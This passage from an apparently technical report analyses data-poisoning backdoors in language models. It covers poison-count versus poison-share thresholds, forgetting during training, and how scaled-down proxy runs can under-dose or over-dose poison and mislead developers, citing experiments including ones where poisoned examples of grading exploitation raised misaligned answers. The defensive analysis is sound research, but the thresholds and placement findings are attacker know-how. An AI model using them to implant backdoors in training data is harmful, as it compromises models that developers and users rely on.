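In real training, λ depends partly on settings that the developer chooses. Most developers of language models use an optimizer called AdamW, which turns gradients into changes to the parameters. At each step it also shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction, a procedure known as weight decay. If η is the learning rate, w the weight decay setting and u the update from the current batch, the parameters θ change as follows:

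θ(new) = (1 − ηw) × θ(old) + u

Applying this rule over and over gives a sum in which older updates carry less weight, as in the toy model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, express the length of this memory as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B/(ηwD)

Here B is the number of tokens in a batch and D is the number in the dataset. If the learning rate were constant and weight decay were the only cause of forgetting, λn would equal 1/τ.

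Bergsma and colleagues tested how well models retain data from different points in training by measuring each finished model's loss on its training batches, in the order it had seen them. They covered about 600 runs, with models from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When runs had the same type of learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same τ, their loss curves had nearly the same shape, even when one run used 1,000 times as much compute as another.

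The count can also govern if a developer adjusts the settings to keep τ the same as the dataset grows, because λn then stays the same too. The model forgets less per document in the larger run, and the final strength is gβ multiplied by a constant. In one set of runs with 20 tokens per parameter, τ was about 0.3. In the toy model, λn would then be about 3.3 and the attacker would need about 3.5 times as many poisoned documents as with no forgetting, but that number would be the same at every scale. If the developer left the settings alone, λn would rise in proportion to D and the share would eventually govern instead.

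Weight decay explains only part of why early updates lose influence. Bergsma and colleagues could predict their curves well only after adding a term for the further influence these updates lose as the rest of the model changes. They measured ordinary text rather than poison, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference.

### How the toy model fares against experiments

Souly and colleagues ran several experiments that varied one training condition at a time. Some results match the toy model, and others show where it is too simple.

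The Pythia experiments varied the share of poisoned passages in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). For a given share, the frequency made little difference to the number of poisoned passages the model needed. That fits the toy model, since a few clean batches should erase very little of the poison's effect.

The toy model gives every poisoned document the same g, so it does not predict that more poisoned documents were needed when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing the poison into fewer batches provides fewer steps. All the passages in a batch contribute to a single update, so a model probably learns much less from 500 poisoned passages in one batch than from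 500 spread over many batches. The number of steps is not the only factor, however, because the runs with more concentrated poison needed slightly fewer steps.

In a large pretraining run this hardly matters, because nearly all of 250 randomly placed documents fall in different batches.

**Learning rate.** A higher learning rate should raise g and lower the threshold count. Souly and colleagues used 1,000 examples to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers change the learning rate with a multiplier. Cutting the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Lower rates also raised the count when they fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests.

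The 16-fold cut in learning rate raised the count 4.5-fold, which is the expected direction but a smaller rise than simple scaling predicts. If g were proportional to the learning rate and the model forgot nothing, the count would have risen 16-fold. Faster forgetting at high learning rates probably accounts for some of the gap. Chang and colleagues found that facts faded more slowly late in pretraining and traced the difference to the lower learning rate. The count is also imprecise because the poisoning experiment tested doses in steps of 10, so the true threshold at the highest rate could be as low as 11.

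In the toy model, the final strength is gβ × e^(−λn) if all the poison comes first and gβ if it all comes last. Evenly mixed poison gives a strength between the two. In the Llama experiments at a constant learning rate, poison placed first was mostly ineffective by the end of training. After 100,000 further clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples came first. Those clean examples were harmless instructions without the trigger, so the model lost the backdoor without training on anything that contradicted it.

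Poison placed last worked well in doses of 100 or more examples, but evenly mixed poison worked best overall. In small doses the order of the results reversed, and 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor when they came first but not when they came last. The clean fine-tuning beforehand had made the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this effect, and the toy model does not produce it.

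The forgetting results also don't fit a single value of λ. If 100,000 clean examples can remove 90% of a backdoor's strength, λn is at least 2.3, and an attack with evenly mixed poison should need about 2.6 times as many poisoned examples as in a very small dataset. But the number needed hardly rose as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The number of gradient steps may explain the difference. The Llama runs used batches of 32 examples, so a block of 100 poisoned examples and their 100 accompanying refusals takes about six steps. When 100 poisoned examples are mixed into a dataset of 10,000, they are spread over about 85 steps. If a model retains a backdoor better after learning it over many separate steps, λ is smaller for mixed poison than for a block. The Pythia runs provide some support for this, because backdoors that had all reached nearly 100% success faded at different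 speeds depending on how the poison had been arranged. The runs tested only three arrangements, and the researchers did not claim to know the pattern.

When the Llama runs used a learning rate that decreased steadily to the end, poison placed last became much less effective because the final steps were so small. Bergsma and colleagues describe a similar case with useful data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on mathematics exercises at the end of pretraining and saw no benefit on a related test, although the 8-billion-parameter version had improved a great deal. The large model's exercises covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell to zero. But a low rate does not always prevent learning. The model in *LMEnt* learned the highest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when its rate was lowest.

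Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, then on clean data for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same pattern that Chang and colleagues found for facts. The toy model assumes exponential decay, which removes the same fraction in every interval and so overstates long-term forgetting. The backdoor still partly worked at the end of the run, although the low learning rate at that stage probably helped preserve it.

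Batch size affects forgetting as well. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 passages to 128, the model learned more from each exposure but forgot faster, and facts had to recur much more often for the learning to accumulate. Changing the batch size between a small run and a large one can therefore alter both g and λ.

### The equations fitted to the results

Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression to summarize some of their experiments in equations that predict the attack success rate as a fraction from 0 to 1. In symbolic regression, a program searches many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. In these equations, n is the total number of examples in the dataset.

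| Experiment | Fitted equation | Poison needed for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama fine-tuning | ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β) | 30, 32 and 34 examples at n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning | ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β) | 32, 35 and 37 examples at the same sizes |
| Pythia pretraining | ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β) | 3.2 batches at any size |

The last column follows from solving each equation for β. The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo shows why dataset size has so little effect. Taking logarithms gives

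ln(1/ASR) = 0.9^β × ln(n/2)

A success rate of 100% makes the left side zero, so ln(1/ASR) measures how far the attack falls short. With no poison it equals ln(n/2), and each poisoned example then cuts it by 10%. A larger dataset only raises the starting point, and raises it slowly. Solving for the count gives

β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

The researchers write that the required number of poisoned examples grows approximately as log log n, the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Squaring the dataset size, from a thousand examples to a million, raises the required number by only about seven.

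Even this small dependence could partly come from the form of the equation. With β = 0, it gives a success rate of 2/n, which would mean that a model with no poison in its data becomes less likely to switch to German merely because the dataset is larger. The researchers' rule for choosing among formulas also favored those that contained both n and β. So the presence of n in the fine-tuning equations is weak evidence that dataset size matters at all.

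The Pythia equation doesn't contain n. It makes sense if its β counts fully poisoned batches of 1,024 passages. The equation then gives a success rate of 48% after two batches, 76% after three and 90% after four, in line with the strong attack the team saw after four. β cannot be a number of passages, because four passages would then give a success rate of 90%, and other runs needed far more.

Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the exact formulas because many functions look alike over the range they tested. Adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the program different mathematical operations, could produce another equation. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the equation predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the reported experiments passed that level at between 50 and 90. At 50 examples in a dataset of 1,000, the equation predicts 97%. This gap is hard to reconcile with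 the fit's reported average error of less than one percentage point, so the measured range is a safer guide than the equation.

### Why an equal count can still be the wrong dose

The threshold count depends on the training recipe as well as the backdoor. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, changing only the learning rate moved the threshold from 20 to 90. Suppose a developer planted the same 50 poisoned examples in a proxy run with a learning-rate multiplier of 16 and a full run with a multiplier of 1. The proxy would acquire the backdoor, but the full run would probably fall short of 80% success. If the multipliers were swapped, the proxy would look much safer than the full run.

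Shrinking the clean data can also spread the poison over fewer gradient steps. At Pythia's batch size, a proxy run on 100 million tokens has only about 48 steps. A proxy that kept all 250 poisoned documents could train on them in at most 48 steps, compared with nearly 250 in the full run. If the number of steps on poisoned data matters, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the proxy would still be under-dosed. A smaller batch would restore the number of steps, but it could also make the model forget faster.

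## How shrinking the dataset changes the dose and the forecast

A proxy run on a random sample of the data can miss a backdoor that the full run would produce, because it trains on too few of the poisoned documents. This can happen even under assumptions that favor the proxy: the poison count alone decides whether a model acquires the backdoor, the threshold count is the same in both runs, and the tester knows the trigger, as a developer who planted the poison would.

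### How many poisoned documents a sample keeps

A proportional proxy keeps each document with probability 1/s. The number of poisoned documents in the sample, X, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in β tosses of a biased coin:

mean of X = β/s

standard deviation of X = √(β/s × (1 − 1/s))

The next table applies these formulas to a full run with 260 billion tokens and 250 poisoned documents. The smaller runs use random samples of its data, at the sizes Souly and colleagues used for their smaller models.

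| Model parameters | Training tokens | Average poison count | Range in about 95% of samples | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 | 5 to 18 | looks clean |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 38 | 27 to 50 | looks clean |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 135 | 119 to 150 | uncertain |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | always 250 | backdoor |

The last column relies on the 2025 pretraining results, in which 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size and 250 worked at every size. The smallest proxy will not get even 100 poisoned documents by chance, since that count is more than 26 standard deviations above the mean for its sample.

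The result of the 7-billion-parameter run is hard to predict. In the 2025 runs, a model of this size began to show the backdoor after seeing about 140 to 150 poisoned documents when the training data contained 250 in total, and after about 125 when it contained 500. So 135 poisoned documents could be slightly too few, or just enough for a weak effect.

At larger shrink factors, the sample often contains no poison at all. If s is 1,000, the average count is 0.25, and the probability that a sample misses all 250 documents is

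(1 − 1/1,000)^250 ≈ 0.78

About 19% of samples would contain one poisoned document and 3% would contain two or more.

Shrink factors of this order are realistic. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a public web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. To choose between filters, they trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on random samples of about 28 billion tokens, so s is about 536 relative to the finished dataset. If that dataset had 250 poisoned documents, 63% of such samples would contain none, and hardly any would contain more than three.

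For each version of the data, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on different samples and averaged their scores. Averaging makes a comparison of filters less noisy, but it does not increase the dose, because each model trains only on its own sample. They also preferred benchmarks whose scores varied little between random samples of the same dataset. This is sensible for judging filters, but it favors tests that are insensitive to rare documents, because those documents differ most between samples.

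The gap is wider in *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to choose data mixtures. Its proxies have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens, while the planned run will train on 6 trillion, so s is 2,000. One comparison used 128 proxies trained on different mixtures. If each drew its own sample from a dataset with 250 poisoned documents, the 128 together would train on only about 16 of them. Separate models don't pool what they learn, so more proxies would not bring any one of them closer to the threshold.

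The binomial formula also assumes that the developer picks documents one at a time, but some developers may find it easier to pick whole files, websites or crawl dates. If all 250 poisoned documents sat in one file and the developer kept one file in 21.7, the average count would still be about 12, but about 95% of samples would have no poison and the other 5% would have all 250. Two developers who followed the same procedure could then reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

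### Why a backdoor can seem to appear suddenly

A developer who trained the four models in the table from smallest to largest would see no effect at 600 million and 2 billion parameters, perhaps a faint one at 7 billion, and a strong backdoor at 13 billion. The increase in poisoned documents from 12 to 250 would alone produce this jump, but the developer could naturally conclude that large models have a weakness that small ones lack.

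The experiments by Souly and colleagues are the control for this interpretation, since all four model sizes learned the backdoor when each received the same 250 documents.

The company-preference experiments by Graf and colleagues show a milder version of the same pattern. With 0.001% poison, the shift in preference rose with model size from 3.0 percentage points to 4.7, 6.5, 11.1 and 11.2. The dose also grew, from about 26,000 tokens of poison to 520,000, so looking only at the poison share would make larger models seem more susceptible to poison. The rise is gradual, probably because a preference can shift by any amount, while a backdoor tends to stay hidden until it is fairly strong.

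Attack success can rise with model size even when the dose stays the same. In the main experiments of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so both the share and the amount of poison were the same. With one of the two triggers, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter one. In a series of proportional proxies, the dose grows along with model size, so the results alone can't separate the two effects.

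### The poison counts that a proportional proxy misses

The full run acquires the backdoor if β is at least T. The proxy trains on about β/s poisoned documents, so it acquires the backdoor only if β/s is at least T, or in other words if β is at least s × T. It therefore misses every poison count in the range

T ≤ β < s × T

The upper end of the range is always s times the lower end, T. If s is 21.7 and T is 250, the range runs from 250 to about 5,400. If T is 101, the lowest value that the 2025 results allow, it runs from 101 to about 2,200.

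The upper end of the range is approximate because the number of poisoned documents in the proxy varies from sample to sample. With 5,400 poisoned documents in the full dataset, the proxy would have about 250 on average, so roughly half of all samples would have too few. The full dataset would need about 6,100 for 97% of samples to have enough.

A larger proxy narrows the range but takes much more compute. When model size and data both shrink by a factor of s, the proxy takes about 1/s² as much compute as the full run.

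| Proxy's training tokens | Shrink factor (s) | Cost relative to the full run | Poison counts missed if T = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 21.7 | 1/470 | 250 to 5,400 |
| 40 billion | 6.5 | 1/42 | 250 to 1,600 |
| 140 billion | 1.9 | 1/3.4 | 250 to 460 |

Even a proxy that costs more than a quarter as much as the full run would miss an attack with 400 documents.

The upper end of the range, expressed as a poison share, depends only on the size of the proxy. With T at 250, a proportional proxy of 12 billion tokens cannot reveal a backdoor whose poison share is below 0.0035%. For a full run of 15 trillion tokens, that proxy would miss every count from 250 to about 312,000.

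The threshold could also change with dataset size, D. If it grows as D^a, the upper end of the missed range is s^(1 − a) times the lower end. In the example, that ratio is 21.7 with a constant threshold (a = 0) and about 9 with a = 0.3, which is roughly the fastest growth that the 2025 pretraining results allow. With a = 1, the ratio is 1 and the missed range disappears.

The most dangerous forecast in the missed range is a false "clean" verdict. A clean 12-billion-token proxy is good evidence that the full dataset doesn't contain 10,000 poisoned documents of this kind, but no evidence that it doesn't contain 250, because the proxy would look clean either way. Repeating the test on ten other random samples would give clean results for the same reason, and a developer could easily mistake them for confirmation.

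Some defenses use this dilution on purpose. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate subsets, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. If 250 poisoned examples were spread evenly over 22 subsets, each classifier would train on about 11. If it took 250 to implant a backdoor, no classifier would acquire it, and the backdoor would not affect the vote. This protects users because the classifiers trained on the diluted data are the ones deployed. A developer who tests a small model on a fraction of the data and then releases a large one trained on all of it does not get this protection, because the released model trains on all the poisoned examples.

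### A worked example from fine-tuning

The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs makes it possible to put numbers on the effect of a wrong dose:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The next table starts from a full dataset of 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It compares random samples of this dataset with reduced datasets that keep all 100 poisoned examples.

| Examples in the run | Poisoned examples in a random sample | Success rate with the random sample | Success rate with all 100 kept |
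|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.6% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 11% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 53% | 86% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 86% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 86% | 86% |

These numbers come from a fitted curve and are not measurements. The curve cannot go above 86%, but one model the team fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

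The random samples also show an apparent onset, this time with no change in the model. Nearly all of the rise in success rate happens between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. A developer who ran only the two smallest samples and drew a straight line through the results would forecast a success rate of about a third for the full dataset, while the equation gives 86%.

Chance matters a good deal in the middle of the table. A one-tenth sample holds 10 poisoned examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The equation gives a success rate of 3% for a sample with 7 and 24% for a sample with 13. Someone who compared two candidate datasets with one such run each could easily judge one to be safer only because its sample happened to include fewer poisoned examples.

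The last column stays at 86% because dataset size has very little effect in the equation. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* reports an earlier experiment that used the same kind of reduction. Datasets larger than 3 million examples were impractical, so the experiment made the dataset smaller and kept the number of poisoned examples fixed.

### A threshold carried upward as a share

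A developer can dose a proxy correctly and still misread the result. For example, a team might plant poison in a 12-billion-token proxy, try several doses and find that 250 documents are enough. Poisoning papers often report shares, so the team might record this threshold as 0.0035% of training tokens. It would then forecast that the 13-billion-parameter run, which uses 260 billion tokens, needs 9.1 million poisoned tokens, or about 5,400 documents, although 250 documents were enough in the actual experiments.

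The forecast overstates the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs by a factor of s, so the error grows with the size of the planned run. For 15 trillion tokens, the same share comes to about 312,000 documents. Treating a published threshold as a fixed percentage can lead to the same mistake. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest clearly effective dose of gibberish poison was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, which is only about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The same percentage of 15 trillion tokens would be about 89,000 such documents.

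An inflated threshold can lead a developer to filter too little. Suppose the developer believes that an attack needs 5,400 documents, and an attacker has placed 5,000. The developer would see no need for a filter. But if 250 documents are enough, a filter has to remove more than 95% of the poison to get below that number, and 98% to bring the count down to 100, a dose known to fail.

### Tests with too much poison

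Researchers who study poisoning on a small budget often choose a share of poisoned data that is sure to have an effect. A common choice is 0.1%. In a 12-billion-token proxy, that is about 7,100 documents, some 29 times the 250 that were enough.

If the backdoor appears at that dose, the researchers learn only that the threshold is no higher than 7,100. A small attack on the full run would succeed if the threshold is 200 but fail if it is 7,000. Scaling up the test with the same share of poisoned data widens the range of possible thresholds.

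*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* shows that a result at 0.1% poison can be a poor guide to lower doses. With a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained at that dose ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. The rate was 0.8% at 0.01% poison (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The drop from 20.0% is partly luck, since that run was the strongest of three at the highest dose, and their average was 10.5%. Even compared with that average, the rate fell by more than 90% when the researchers cut the poison tenfold.

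The same experiments are too noisy to locate a threshold. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, single runs gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Document count, poisoned share and model size don't explain why the middle-sized model had the highest rate. Document counts from different studies may also represent different amounts of text. Judging by the shares, the poisoned documents here averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them hold around 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for 250 documents in the gibberish experiments.

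Over-dosing also distorts tests of defenses. In a proxy run with 7,100 poisoned documents, a filter that removes 90% of them would leave about 710. The backdoor would still form, and the filter would appear useless. If an attacker had placed 1,000 poisoned documents in the full run, the same filter would leave about 100, too few to produce the gibberish backdoor at any model size tested in the 2025 experiments.

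Graf and colleagues observed this insensitivity in their largest model. Cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of tokens reduced the shift in preference only from 19.0 to 18.7 points, while the next tenfold cut, to 0.001%, reduced it to 11.2. A filter tested only at the highest dose could therefore remove 90% of the poison with almost no visible benefit.

A high share of poisoned examples can even hide their effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone and saw no backdoor. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model showed the backdoor behavior on 72% of triggered prompts.

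### Repeated passes over the data

When a model goes over the same data more than once, the number of poisoned documents in the dataset differs from the number of times the model trains on one. If a developer keeps a fraction f of the documents and makes r passes over them, the average number of exposures to poison is

E = β × f × r

Suppose a developer wants a proxy run of 12 billion tokens but prepares a sample of only 1.2 billion and trains on it ten times. On average, the sample contains 1.15 of the 250 poisoned documents, which gives 11.5 exposures, the same as one pass over 12 billion different tokens. But the number of exposures varies much more from sample to sample. About 31% of such samples contain no poison, and the rest give 10, 20, 30 or more exposures, because the model sees each poisoned document ten times.

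To give the model 250 exposures to poison, the developer would need about 217 passes over the 1.2 billion tokens in the sample. That is 260 billion tokens of training, as many as in the full run. A random sample has, on average, the same share of poison as the full dataset, so extra passes don't change the number of exposures per token.

How much a repeated document counts compared with a new one is uncertain. The 2025 pretraining experiments used distinct documents. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts per experiment, so they raised the dose by repeating them. If the texts averaged 50 tokens, each appeared about 13 times in the smallest model's training data at the lowest share, and about 260 times in the largest model's. The effect grew, so repetition can strengthen a learned preference. This is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the model has to learn to produce the backdoor behavior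 only after a trigger.

Developers also repeat data in full runs when good sources are too small for the planned amount of training. *Repetition Mismatch* examines how this affects small experiments meant to find the best mix of a small, high-quality source, such as selected Wikipedia articles, and plentiful web text. If a proxy keeps the whole small source but trains for only a sixteenth as long, it repeats that source a sixteenth as often. With a 1.17-billion-parameter model, a forecast from one such proxy missed the best proportion of web text by 85 percentage points. Cutting the small source to a sixteenth of its size as well, so that each remaining document recurred as often as in the full run, reduced the error to 10 points.

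That correction does not restore the poison dose. Suppose the small source contains 100 poisoned documents and the full run goes over it 8 times, for 800 exposures. The uncorrected proxy has all 100 documents but completes only half a pass, which gives 50 exposures. The corrected proxy has about 6 of them and makes 8 passes, which also gives about 50. It predicts the best mixture far better than the uncorrected proxy, but still has only about one-sixteenth of the full run's exposures.

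The researchers kept the first sixteenth of the documents rather than a random sixteenth. If a source is sorted by date or website, the first sixteenth could contain all of the poison or none of it. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question how to sample a dataset that the full run will repeat, even for ordinary data.

### Sources that grow or shrink at different rates

A larger run can have a higher dose than a smaller one, even if the attacker adds nothing, when developers repeat the same data more often. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents an open model family, describes a late training stage that uses a smaller, carefully chosen mix. To keep the proportions of the sources roughly constant, the developers used their Stack Exchange data twice in a 100-billion-token mix and four times in a 300-billion-token mix. If that data contained 100 poisoned documents, a model would have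 200 exposures to them with the smaller mix and 400 with the larger. If a backdoor required 250 exposures, only the larger mix would produce it.

Developers can widen the gap by changing the data mix after the proxy runs. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a later model in the family, developers trained many proxies with 30 million parameters to set the proportions of topics in the web text. They then repeated higher-quality pages more often in the final mix. A poisoned page that scored well would be repeated too, adding exposures that the proxy runs did not include.

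If the full run repeats a source u times and the proxy takes a random sample of it without repeats, the missed range becomes

T/u ≤ β < s × T

With u = 4, T = 250 and s = 21.7, the range starts at 63 documents instead of 250 and still ends at about 5,400. This assumes that a repeated document counts as much as a new one, so 63 is too low if repeats count for less.

In other cases, a source shrinks less than the rest of the data. A developer may keep a small reference collection whole because a tiny sample of it would be useless, and sample only the web text. The number of exposures is then a sum over the sources:

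E = β₁f₁r₁ + β₂f₂r₂ + …

Take a full run with 2 billion tokens from a reference collection and 258 billion from the web, with one pass over each. A 12-billion-token proxy keeps the whole collection and fills the remaining 10 billion tokens with a random sample of the web text. The dose in the proxy depends on where the poison is:

| Location of the 250 poisoned documents | Average count in the proxy | Poison share compared with the full run |
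|---|---|---|
| All in the web text | 10 | 0.8 times |
| 200 in the web text, 50 in the collection | 58 | 5 times |
| All in the collection | 250 | 21.7 times |

In the middle row, the proxy has a higher share of poison than the full run but less than a quarter of the count. If the poison's effect depends on the count, the proxy is under-dosed, although a developer who compared only the shares would think the test exaggerated the danger. In the bottom row, the proxy has the right dose by accident. A developer who doesn't know where the poison is can't tell which row applies, so they can't calculate the poison's shrink factor from the sizes of the two datasets alone.

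## Effects that depend on the share of poison or on the clean data around it

The poison count alone determines the result only when the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned behavior. Otherwise, the number of relevant clean documents matters too. They usually weaken the poison, but in some recent experiments the poison had almost no effect until researchers added clean data.

### When clean documents contradict the poison

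A short calculation shows how a share can come to matter. Suppose that β poisoned documents show the attacker's behavior in a certain situation, and m clean documents show normal behavior in the same situation. If the model gives the attacker's behavior a probability of q, its total loss on these documents is

−β ln q − m ln(1 − q)

and the value of q that makes this smallest is

q = β/(β + m)

For a trigger phrase that no clean document contains, m is zero and the best q is 1, however much other text the dataset holds. The remaining question is whether the count, β, is large enough to move the model that far. For a claim about an ordinary subject, m grows with the dataset, so the share of poison decides where the model would settle if it trained for long enough. This can happen without the heavy forgetting that produced a share rule in the toy model.

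In a full run with 250 documents that make a false claim and 2,250 that state the truth, q is 10%. If the dataset shrinks 21.7-fold, a proportional proxy has about 12 false documents and 104 true ones, and q is still 10%. A count-preserving proxy has 250 false documents and 104 true ones, so q is 71%.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments close to this case, in which researchers continued the pretraining of several models on mixtures of false and correct statements. Models of every size moved steadily toward the false answers as the proportion of false statements rose. But even when 90% or all of the statements were false, the rate of false answers peaked at about 64%, perhaps because the models had learned the correct answers in their original pretraining. The trend is weaker evidence for a share rule than it looks, because raising the share of false statements in a run of fixed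 length also raises their number.

The company-preference experiments by Graf and colleagues had no trigger either, yet several of their results lined up better by token count than by share. A plausible reason is that little ordinary web text compares Boeing with Airbus, so m was small. Even without a trigger, then, the share determines the effect only if the clean data also contains a good deal of material on the same point.

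### Phantom transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, make the most direct claim that the effect depends on the share of poison. They studied how a model can pick up an attitude from training data that never states it. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary instructions. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favorable to it. What was left looked like a dataset of concise answers, but a student model fine-tuned on it still picked up the attitude and often named the target when asked for its favorite religion or country.

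To vary the dose, Draganov and colleagues trained students on datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples, part poisoned and part clean. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both are 40% poison, and the team concludes that the percentage of poison determines its effect, in contrast to the results of Souly and colleagues.

That comparison alone can't establish the conclusion. Doubling the count from 2,000 to 4,000 examples left the effect unchanged, but this could happen even if the effect depended on the count, as long as the dose curve is flat over that range. 2,000 examples might already have had the full effect, or 4,000 might still have been too few to have much.

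Another of their results makes saturation less likely. When they filled the rest of the dataset with a weaker kind of poisoned example instead of clean ones, the attack worked significantly better. If the poison had already had its full effect, the extra poison should have added nothing. But this change raised both the count and the share of poison, so it doesn't show which of the two matters. Their datasets also differed only twofold in size, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the size of their fine-tuning datasets a hundredfold.

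A decisive test would keep the poison fixed and add clean data. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes fairly close. It tested subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that has no visible connection with the trait, such as lists of numbers. When a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait, the trait almost stopped passing to the student. If the total stayed the same, the poison count fell by only a quarter, a small change for so large an effect. The clean lists probably weakened the attack themselves, as the calculation above would suggest, because they showed normal behavior on the same task.

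Even for hidden attitudes, the share of poison does not fully determine the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models only on number lists from a biased teacher, so the share was always 100%. More lists still gave stronger transfer. Repeating a small set more often did not have the same effect, so they conclude that the number of different examples matters. A proxy run that makes up for missing poison by repeating its few poisoned examples would therefore still be under-dosed for this kind of attack.

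They also found that the effect depends on how the student trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student that updated all its parameters named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. Phantom transfer was also stronger with LoRA. A developer who used LoRA in the proxy run to save money and full fine-tuning in the real run could see a strong effect in the proxy that the real run would not have, even with the same dataset.

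### Poison that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues ran the fixed-count test that the phantom transfer comparison lacks, on a related effect with a trigger. Their result contradicts both the rule that only the poison count matters and the rule that only the share matters. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. As Clarke and colleagues added lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student began to answer Michael, and only Michael, in German. The effect kept growing as the poisoned share fell from 100% to under 5% with the count unchanged. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

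They found the same pattern in two settings where the training answers didn't come from a biased teacher:

| Behavior after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without them | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading a marked digit as a 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

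The first two rows concern an 8-billion-parameter language model and the last a small image classifier.

Adding data also lengthens training, which could have explained the rise. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained the German student on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it never answered in German. With twenty times as much poison and no clean data, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. In the image classifier, adding the same number of correctly labeled digits from unpoisoned classes lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones.

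The effect also appears with a more worrying behavior. The poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work was graded, under an instruction that openly asked for this. Developers sometimes train with such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model won't behave badly without it. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. Training on 970 examples, all poisoned, raised this to 6.7%. When only 20% of the 970 examples were poisoned, or about 194, the rate was 15.7%, more than twice as high. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near its original level. The figures for the trained models are each run's highest rate during training, so they may overstate how often a finished model would give misaligned answers.

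### Why clean data shifts the behavior onto the trigger

Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, so training only on these examples doesn't establish which of the two should produce the behavior. Clean examples contain the task without the behavior, which rules out the task as the cue.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a regression, a statistical model that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. The task has weight u and the trigger has weight v. With β poisoned and n clean examples, fitting the regression means minimizing

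β(1 − u − v)² + (d + kn)u² + cv²

The first term pushes u + v toward 1, because every poisoned example shows the behavior. The number k, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, so kn measures the evidence that the task alone doesn't produce the behavior. The constants d and c are penalties that keep the model near its starting point. Clarke and colleagues assume that d is much smaller than c. The task takes up most of a prompt and the trigger is only a name, so a smaller weight on the task achieves the same change.

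Setting both derivatives to zero gives β(1 − u − v) = (d + kn)u = cv, and solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/β + c/(d + kn))

The next table uses their illustrative constants, d = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and k = 1.

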